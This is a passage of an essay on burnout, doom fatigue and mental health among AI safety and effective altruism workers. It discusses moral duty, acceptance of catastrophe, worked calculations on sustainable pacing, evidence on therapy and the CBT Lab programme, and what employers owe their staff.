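Rodriguez, who decided to have a child, objected on the 80,000 Hours podcast that knowing what she values doesn't tell her what she ought to do, and that perhaps she ought to have given up motherhood to do more good. Greenberg replied that "should" makes sense only relative to a goal, as in "you should use a hammer if you want to drive in a nail." He considers a "should" without a goal gibberish, though he acknowledged that many philosophers disagree. He also asked what people who reject objective moral truth but live as though they must maximise the good could base that duty on, except their own values.

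This won't persuade anyone who believes in moral truths, and some people who don't are unpersuaded too. acotra also rejects objective morality, yet she still thinks that some people are doing the wrong thing and need to stop, whatever they value. She admits she doesn't fully understand how both can be true. Greenberg has a more practical argument for people who still believe they must do the most good. Extinction is already terrible by nearly everyone's values, and devotion to a stricter theory such as utilitarianism might burn people out, which would defeat its purpose. But this argument gives such people a reason to see their friends only insofar as doing so keeps them effective, and Greenberg himself thinks that having to justify friendship this way leads to self-deception.

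### Living with expected catastrophe

Doom fatigue is weariness from believing for a long time that catastrophe is likely. Some people find relief in working to prevent it. Respondents to Greenberg's survey said their anxiety fell once they started doing something about the problem, and a couple said the work had improved their mental health. This relief may not last if they stop believing their efforts can succeed.

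Greenberg recommends acceptance for some of these people. He means that they should stop mentally rebelling against the possibility of catastrophe while still trying to prevent it. He compares them to a patient who probably has a year to live but might recover. The patient can face the likelihood of death and still do everything that might help, and will probably do it better than someone in denial. Greenberg also mentions his grandfather, who had good reason to fear that the Nazis would take over the world, and went to fight them.

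In *Another Way to Be Okay* (2023), Gretta Duleba, a mother of three who helps people with relationship problems, explains how she reaches acceptance. She pictures the future she used to expect, reminds herself that it was only ever a prediction, and compares it with the one she now thinks is real. She lets the anger and sadness build and subside, then gets on with her life. For a large loss, she has to do this many times. She also gives people permission to work on something unrelated to the danger. One reader commented "I am still not okay," envied their wife for knowing nothing about the subject, and was thinking of leaving LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, for good.

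In a companion essay, *A Way To Be Okay*, Duncan Sabien (2023) writes that he thinks it frighteningly likely that he will die before his child turns twelve. He defines victory as having done the best he could with what he had, because he can achieve that whatever happens to the world. This seems to conflict with Soares's view that only results count, but Sabien believes that the two of them do much the same thing. The views are compatible if people use results to choose their actions and effort to judge themselves. Asking "did I do my best?" could still keep the guilty researcher at her desk until midnight. Sabien replies that people at their limit often only imagine that they had more to give.

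After an exchange with Strohl, Sabien wrote in a postscript that he had been wrong and that people should be potential "Knights of Infinite Resignation". The phrase comes from Kierkegaard, whose knight gives up all hope of getting what he most wants but still wants it. This is harder than redefining victory because the person still feels the pain of the loss.

Giving up the idea of an easier life can also bring relief. *Uncertainty about my impact used to cause tons of anxiety* describes one person's realisation that they would keep trying even with basically no hope. They felt liberated because they no longer had an easier life to compare theirs with. But advising people to give up that idea could be dangerous for those Torges described, who already feel unable to leave a draining job.

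Rodriguez focuses on the cases where effort can matter. She lets herself feel sad about the worlds where disaster is unavoidable, then acts as if she lived in one where it can be avoided. This is a sound way to choose between projects. Suppose she puts an 80% chance on unavoidable disaster, 15% on there being no danger, and 5% on a danger that her work could help avert. Her work changes nothing in 95% of cases, so the best project is whichever does most in the other 5%. But she can't use the same reasoning to decide how much to work. An evening with her child is worth something in every case, perhaps most of all if disaster is coming, and if she ignored the 95% she would work too much.

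Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, criticised a similar habit in "Death with Dignity", a post published on 1 April 2022 and written partly as an April Fools' joke. He said that humanity was not going to survive AI and that people should help it fail with more dignity, which he measured by the logarithm of the odds of survival. On that scale, raising the chance from 1% to 2% earns about one bit of dignity, while raising it from 40% to 50% earns only about 0.6, even though the larger rise saves ten times as many lives on average. The scale gives people who are almost sure of failure something they can still achieve. It needn't distort their choices, because a bigger improvement from the same starting point always earns more.

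Yudkowsky warned people not to adopt a hopeful assumption by reasoning that everyone is dead anyway if it is false. He thought that people who allow themselves one such assumption soon add others, until their plans no longer apply to the real world. Rodriguez's approach avoids this only if she remembers how unlikely her 5% is. Jeffrey Ladish replied to Yudkowsky on LessWrong with the advice to "play to your outs", which in card games means playing for the draws that could still win. He worried that talk of dying with dignity would encourage people to give up.

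Another objection on LessWrong is that the right attitude depends on how soon and how likely one thinks catastrophe is. Duleba advises people to mix work and play evenly from now on instead of working hard for a payoff decades later. That is reasonable for someone who sees a 90% chance that everyone will be dead in five years, but someone who sees a 10% chance over thirty years will probably need retirement savings. Mourning the future also makes less sense for someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely. Choosing a useful level of fear and judging oneself by effort make sense on either estimate, so people whose estimates change as new AI models come out could start there.

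## Do pacing, therapy and better working conditions help?

People who have stopped using guilt to motivate themselves can still work too much. When Greenberg's team asked survey respondents what they would tell a similar person about to start in the same field, many recommended a sustainable pace. They warned that people who sacrifice everything for the work often burn out and leave, or alternate between working as hard as possible and being unable to work. One respondent, whom Rodriguez quoted on the 80,000 Hours podcast, had gone from frantic work to being "deeply burnt out and procrastinating".

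### Rest, early signs and the news

Time off doesn't always provide rest. In *My realizations about how to treat Burnout, while at CFAR*, laurenlee distinguishes rest days from recovery days, drawing on time spent working at the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning. On a recovery day, people are so drained that they can do little except sleep, watch Netflix or play video games. On a rest day, they have the energy to cook, see friends or go dancing, and they have no obligations, not even a promise to go to a party. Someone who spends every weekend recovering may go months without resting. When Helen Toner, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and later in AI policy, asks overworked people about their last day off, some tell her that they got nothing done on Sunday. She doesn't count that as a break, because they had been trying to work.

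Survey respondents also advised people to act on early signs, such as waking up stressed or sleeping badly, instead of waiting for a collapse. Toner compares working on the edge of burnout to drunk driving, because it also endangers the people who have to take over the work. When she had too many projects at Open Philanthropy, she finally told her manager, Holden Karnofsky, who thanked her and asked her to come to him first if it happened again. She realised that working evenings and weekends might add 25 to 50% to her hours, whereas dropping less important tasks might make her five or ten times more effective. The second estimate is only a guess, but an overloaded person can try dropping tasks before giving up weekends.

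Greenberg thinks that constantly checking AI news keeps anxiety going, just as constantly checking the weather does for a friend of his who is terrified of flying. The friend flies regularly but cancels if the weather looks doubtful, so he has learned only that flying is safe for people who check the weather. Rodriguez pointed out that existential risks, unlike flying, really are dangerous, but following every new announcement doesn't make anyone safer. Greenberg subscribes to a service that sends him one news story a day, and he suggests that people who need to follow AI more closely choose a few trusted sources and ignore the rest.

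Respondents also recommended having friends outside the field, who can offer a break from the constant talk of AI in places like the Bay Area. All this advice is plausible and most of it is cheap to follow, but nobody seems to have tested it on effective altruists.

### Does a sustainable pace achieve more?

People who recommend pacing often add that it gets more done. Greenberg says nobody wins a race by running at maximum speed at every moment. Whether this holds for work depends on how productive the extra hours are and how likely a collapse is, as an invented example shows.

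Suppose a researcher has 104 weeks to work on a problem. If she works 60 hours a week, only 50 of those hours are useful because she is tired, and she risks a collapse in which she would lose 26 weeks of work. If she works 45 hours a week, all of them are useful and she does not risk a collapse. Without a collapse, the longer week yields 5,200 useful hours in total and the shorter one 4,680. With a collapse, she would lose 26 × 50 = 1,300 useful hours. If *p* is the probability of a collapse, the longer week yields 5,200 − 1,300*p* useful hours on average, which is less than 4,680 only if *p* exceeds 40%.

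If all 60 hours were useful, the slower pace would never produce more useful hours. Even if she were certain to collapse, she would still work 78 weeks of 60 hours, or 4,680 hours, the same total as at the slower pace. The original example also favours the slower pace by assuming it carries no risk, though people can burn out on 45 hours a week. If the shorter week in that example carried a 10% risk of the same collapse, the longer one would be better until its own risk reached 49%.

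Other assumptions favour the slower pace. The table keeps the 50 and 45 useful hours and changes what a collapse costs.

| Situation | Risk above which 45 hours a week achieves more |
|---|---|
| Collapse costs 26 of 104 weeks | 40% |
| She leaves for good after one year of two | 20% |
| She leaves for good after two years of a ten-year career | 12.5% |
| Only the next 52 weeks matter, and a collapse would cost 26 of them | 20% |
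| Only the next 52 weeks matter, and a collapse would come later | None |

Permanent departures make the biggest difference, and about half of the burned-out activists Gorski interviewed left their movements for good. Short AI timelines, the belief that transformative AI will arrive soon, could justify either sprinting or a slower pace. Someone who thinks only the next year matters should sprint if she is confident she can last that long. If she might collapse after six months, she has less time to make up the loss than someone with a long career ahead. The calculation also leaves out the misery of collapsing.

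Research on long hours partly supports the assumption that the extra hours yield little. John Pencavel (2015) analysed records of British munitions workers, mostly women, from the First World War. Output rose in proportion to hours up to about 49 a week and more slowly after that, and workers produced little more in 70 hours than in 56. But in a Dutch call centre, Marion Collewet and Jan Sauermann (2017) found that 1% more working time produced about 0.9% more output. Most of those agents worked part-time, so the result is weak evidence about 60-hour weeks. Both jobs are also very different from research.

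Toner thinks 40 to 50 hours a week is reasonable for most people, but she warns that people count hours differently. When staff at Open Philanthropy and the charity evaluator GiveWell timed their work with an app, some stopped the clock whenever they sat and thought, while others left it running as they checked Twitter. One person could record 45 hours for a week that another would record as 60.

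### What people say helped them

Greenberg's team asked respondents what had helped them most, then calculated what share of the people who had tried each remedy mentioned it. Therapy, medication and talking to friends and family ranked highest. This is weak evidence that the remedies work. Someone who starts therapy in a terrible month and later feels better might have recovered anyway, and people whom nothing helped may have left the field before the survey. The measure also favours memorable remedies. Nearly everyone has tried to sleep more, but few would call it the most helpful thing they did, even if it helped all of them a little.

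In *Mental health and your career*, 80,000 Hours advises people to make mental health their top priority if that would help, both for their own sake and for their altruistic goals. The organisation adds that its staff aren't mental health experts and that people with serious problems should see a doctor first.

In a well-known recovery story, *How I solved my problems with low energy or burnout*, a community organiser called Luise describes spending months trying to be productive in every waking moment, without a day off. She was badly fatigued about two days a week and sometimes found even a simple email too hard. When she switched to a 40-hour week, her bad days fell to about two a month. A month later she deliberately overworked to see what would happen, and stopped near the end of the third week after three days of full fatigue. She concluded that she had been burned out. An expensive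 blood test had found nothing, and she suspected that many people look for a medical cause when they should look at how they live.

On 3 October 2026, Luise added a note saying that she probably has ME/CFS, a chronic illness, and that it had caused her low energy all along. Her experiments could not have revealed this, because exertion makes ME/CFS worse, so shorter hours would help with either condition. But people with ME/CFS who copy her by pushing themselves to find their limit can make themselves much sicker. Keeping a daily record of bad days, as she did, is safer.

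The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement's groups and conferences, paid Elizabeth to review the research on burnout. She found few specific recommendations. People who sleep well and feel supported at work tend to burn out less, and people with unclear goals tend to burn out more. Burnout falls after a holiday, but the benefit disappears in less than three weeks. Elizabeth suspects that holidays may help people who love a very demanding job more than people who hate theirs, and that studies include too few people who love such jobs to show this. Luise, by contrast, tells anyone who suspects burnout to take a holiday at once. Both could be right if people use the holiday to arrange a different job or workload to come back to. Elizabeth also recommends keeping enough savings to be able to leave a job.

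### Rethink Wellbeing's groups

The programme with the most data on effective altruists is the CBT Lab, run by the nonprofit Rethink Wellbeing. Participants meet online for 90 minutes a week in groups of about five to seven, guided by a trained volunteer, and practise techniques from a workbook between sessions. A clinical psychologist supervises. The programme takes four to five hours a week for 12 weeks, and grants cover the cost.

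A member of Rethink Wellbeing's staff has said that earlier groups suggest a gain of 4 to 8 productive hours a week, though not all of this is extra time worked. In the 2023 pilot, which 42 people attended, Rethink Wellbeing reported a gain of about nine hours a week, about half from working longer and half from participants' own ratings of how productive they had been. For a later group, it reported about eight extra hours, of which participants considered about six "impactful".

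The fullest results come from *Effectiveness of “The CBT Lab”, a Guided Group-Based Self-Help Program* (Kuhlmeier, Bernecker and colleagues, 2026), which followed 218 people who took the standard course between 2023 and 2025. Several of the programme's staff co-wrote it. Average depression scores started at about 9 on a 24-point scale and fell by 1.9 to 2.6 points. Productivity rose by roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. Anxiety fell every year, but the drop was clearly larger than chance could explain only in 2025.

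There was no untreated control group, so nobody knows how much of the improvement the programme caused. People tend to sign up for help when they feel unusually bad, and many would feel better 12 weeks later anyway. Rethink Wellbeing had hoped to run a randomised trial in 2024. It instead let participants choose between versions of the programme, according to its registration, *Global Controlled Trial on Effects of an Online Self-Help Program*. The organisation acknowledges that the results are not causal estimates. Kuhlmeier and colleagues compared three of the versions and found no reliable difference in outcomes, even though people in a reduced version attended 51% of sessions, against 81% in the standard one. The groups may have been too small to show a difference, or the sessions may matter less than the organisers think.

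Few people seem to drop out. Three of the 42 left the pilot, average attendance in the standard course was 81 to 90%, and Rethink Wellbeing's *Deliver mental-health outcomes similar to 1:1 psychotherapy* gives a completion rate of 85 to 95%. Participants now pay a $200 deposit, less in poorer countries, and get it back if they attend eight of the nine sessions and fill in the surveys, so future attendance will partly reflect the deposit. Missing answers are a bigger concern, because the test statistics in the comparison of versions imply that only about 95 of 137 participants supplied a depression score at week 12. If people who had gained little were less likely to reply, the average improvement would look too large.

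A reader of the pilot results worried that promising productivity would add to the pressure that makes effective altruists ill. Sam Bernecker, who managed the programme, replied that the promise attracts people who feel they don't deserve help for their own sake, and that once they join, they can address their belief that they have to be productive to be worth anything.

### Trials in other jobs

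Randomised trials with other workers give better evidence, but many recruited people on sick leave with depression, anxiety or stress disorders rather than burnout. *Psychological Treatment of Exhaustion Due to Persistent Non-Traumatic Stress* (Clason van de Leur, Jovicic and colleagues, 2023) notes that there is no international agreement on how to treat such exhaustion.

Therapy seems to help these people return to work. *Practical pathway for the management of depression in the workplace* describes a meta-analysis in which therapy raised the odds of returning by 54% compared with usual care. If half of patients would return with usual care, about 61% would return with therapy, though the true effect could be close to nothing or considerably larger. Programmes that also dealt with the patient's work did better. *Metacognitive therapy and work-focus for patients with depression* reports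 a Norwegian trial with 236 patients. Those who received therapy for worry and rumination along with help with work were more likely to be back at work after 12 weeks than those on a waiting list. A similar treatment might suit people who can't switch off from AI safety, but few of Greenberg's respondents appeared to have a clinical disorder, so they may have less to gain.

For people who are still working, the evidence on individual help is mixed. *Workplace Mental Health Programs for Healthcare Workers* concludes that mindfulness, CBT and positive psychology can reduce burnout and distress, although most studies followed people for only one to six months. In *Employee well-being outcomes from individual-level mental health interventions*, William Fleming (2024) used a survey of 46,336 workers in 233 British organisations and found that those who had taken part in resilience training, mindfulness,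 relaxation classes or wellbeing apps were no better off than those who had not. Only volunteering was linked to better well-being.

Fleming compared people at one point in time. If stressed workers are more likely to sign up for a relaxation class, the class could help them without the comparison showing it. But trials can overstate the benefit, because they often test carefully run programmes on people who are keen to take part. An employer who buys a meditation app for everyone will probably get a result closer to Fleming's.

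Changing the job is harder to study. Bes, Shoman and colleagues (2023), in *Organizational interventions and occupational burnout*, searched 2,425 records for controlled trials that measured exhaustion and could include only 11 articles. The healthcare review found ten studies of organisational changes, and the most rigorous showed no benefit. A broader overview, *How effective are organizational-level interventions in improving the psychosocial work environment*, rates the evidence as strong that such changes can reduce burnout, but the reductions are small. It covers two reviews that compared changing the job with helping the individual, and they reached opposite conclusions about which works better. Another review it covers found that doing both worked better, and for longer, than changing the job alone.

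It is unclear whether shorter hours reduce burnout. *Individual and organizational interventions to reduce burnout in resident physicians* found that changes to working hours lowered exhaustion by 0.20 standard deviations, but the plausible range runs from a fall of 0.58 to a rise of 0.17, so a worthwhile benefit can't be ruled out. The current limit for residents in the United States is 80 hours a week, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of going from 60 hours to 45.

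### Is support worth paying for?

A member of the AI safety community asked Claude Fable 5, an AI model, to estimate how much output the field loses to mental health problems. Its estimate was 6 to 7%, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between about 3 and 13%. If the field has 1,100 full-time staff, that is the work of about 70 people. The person had only skimmed the model's reasoning but suspected the real loss was larger. Rethink Wellbeing estimated 5 to 10% for effective altruism by assuming that 10 to 30% of people have poor mental health and that each of them loses 35% of their productivity. Neither estimate involved measuring anyone's output. Elizabeth notes that studies have had mixed results on whether burnout lowers productivity, and that some find burned-out people produce more, perhaps because high standards cause both burnout and higher output.

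A similar objection applies to the estimate for AI safety. People work hard and change careers because they think the stakes are enormous, and the same belief makes them anxious. Convincing them that less is at stake might relieve the anxiety, but the field might also lose their effort, so it could not recover the whole 6 to 7%. This is a good argument against trying to make people care less, but a much weaker one against treating insomnia, since someone can sleep better and still think that AI is dangerous.

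The CBT Lab could be worthwhile even if its true effect is much smaller than participants report. A participant spends about 54 hours on it. If she gained four productive hours a week, she would recover that time in about 14 weeks, and if she gained one, in about a year. Rethink Wellbeing calculated that the programme might do more good per dollar than GiveWell's top charities, assuming that it cost about $350 per person and that participants gained six hours a week for 18 months. Its published results stop at 12 weeks. A trial with a waiting-list control group and a one-year follow-up would test whether the gain is that large and whether it lasts.

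More money for therapists might not be enough. A directory for the community lists 80 providers. One coach who has worked with effective altruists for nearly five years has had only about a dozen enquiries from them outside conferences, and took on fewer than half. Yet more than 350 people applied to Rethink Wellbeing in 2023, and over 60% of effective altruists in a survey it cites preferred peer groups. Price or a preference for groups may explain the difference in demand. Staff at Rethink Wellbeing also say they have trouble reaching people who don't read the movement's forums.

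Confidentiality may put some people off therapy, because AI safety researchers may have signed nondisclosure agreements or know of dangerous techniques that they shouldn't describe to an outside therapist. Often they won't need to, because someone can say she is terrified of having missed something in a safety test without naming the model. Therapists within the field would understand more, but a LessWrong commenter warned that people whose colleagues, friends and support group are all the same people can end up in something like a cult. A researcher who tells her support group that she hasn't been able to work for a month may also later need a reference from one of its members. Online groups can reduce this risk by bringing together people from different organisations and countries.

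### What employers owe their staff

An experienced effective altruist once told a friend who was joining an existential-risk organisation that the organisation would not try to protect her from burnout, so she would have to decide how much to protect herself. Another effective altruist objected that an organisation would be foolish to ignore such a common and devastating problem. The adviser replied that the organisation surely did something about burnout, but that other priorities would often come first, and that corporate lawyers and medical residents work long hours for years.

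The advice is sensible for a new employee, but it doesn't excuse the employer. Elizabeth thinks that people who are determined to overwork will do so anywhere, yet she considers organisations the right place for most interventions because they set the incentives. She recommends that they make roles clear and train managers, which employees can't do for themselves, and that they judge people by results instead of hours. She also criticises setting goals so high that people should expect to reach only 60 to 70% of them, a practice she attributes to Google, because people never get to feel that they have succeeded. Social support is harder to organise. Residents of the EA Hotel, a group house for effective altruists, said that nightly shared dinners worked well, but Elizabeth finds shared meals stressful.

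Toner asks managers to notice when people are overloaded and to stay calm when they admit it. She warns that staff may take an email sent on a Saturday as an order to reply. She doesn't rule out periods of very hard work, but thinks people should choose them on purpose, tell their colleagues about these periods and make sure they end.

An employer also has less reason to prevent burnout if the consequences will fall on others. In the invented example, an organisation that hired the researcher for three months at 60 hours a week would get 50 useful hours from her each week instead of 45. If she collapsed in month five, she and her next employer would bear the loss. Since so many people in AI safety work on short fellowships, funders who pay for successive placements may have a stronger interest in a sustainable pace than the host organisations do.
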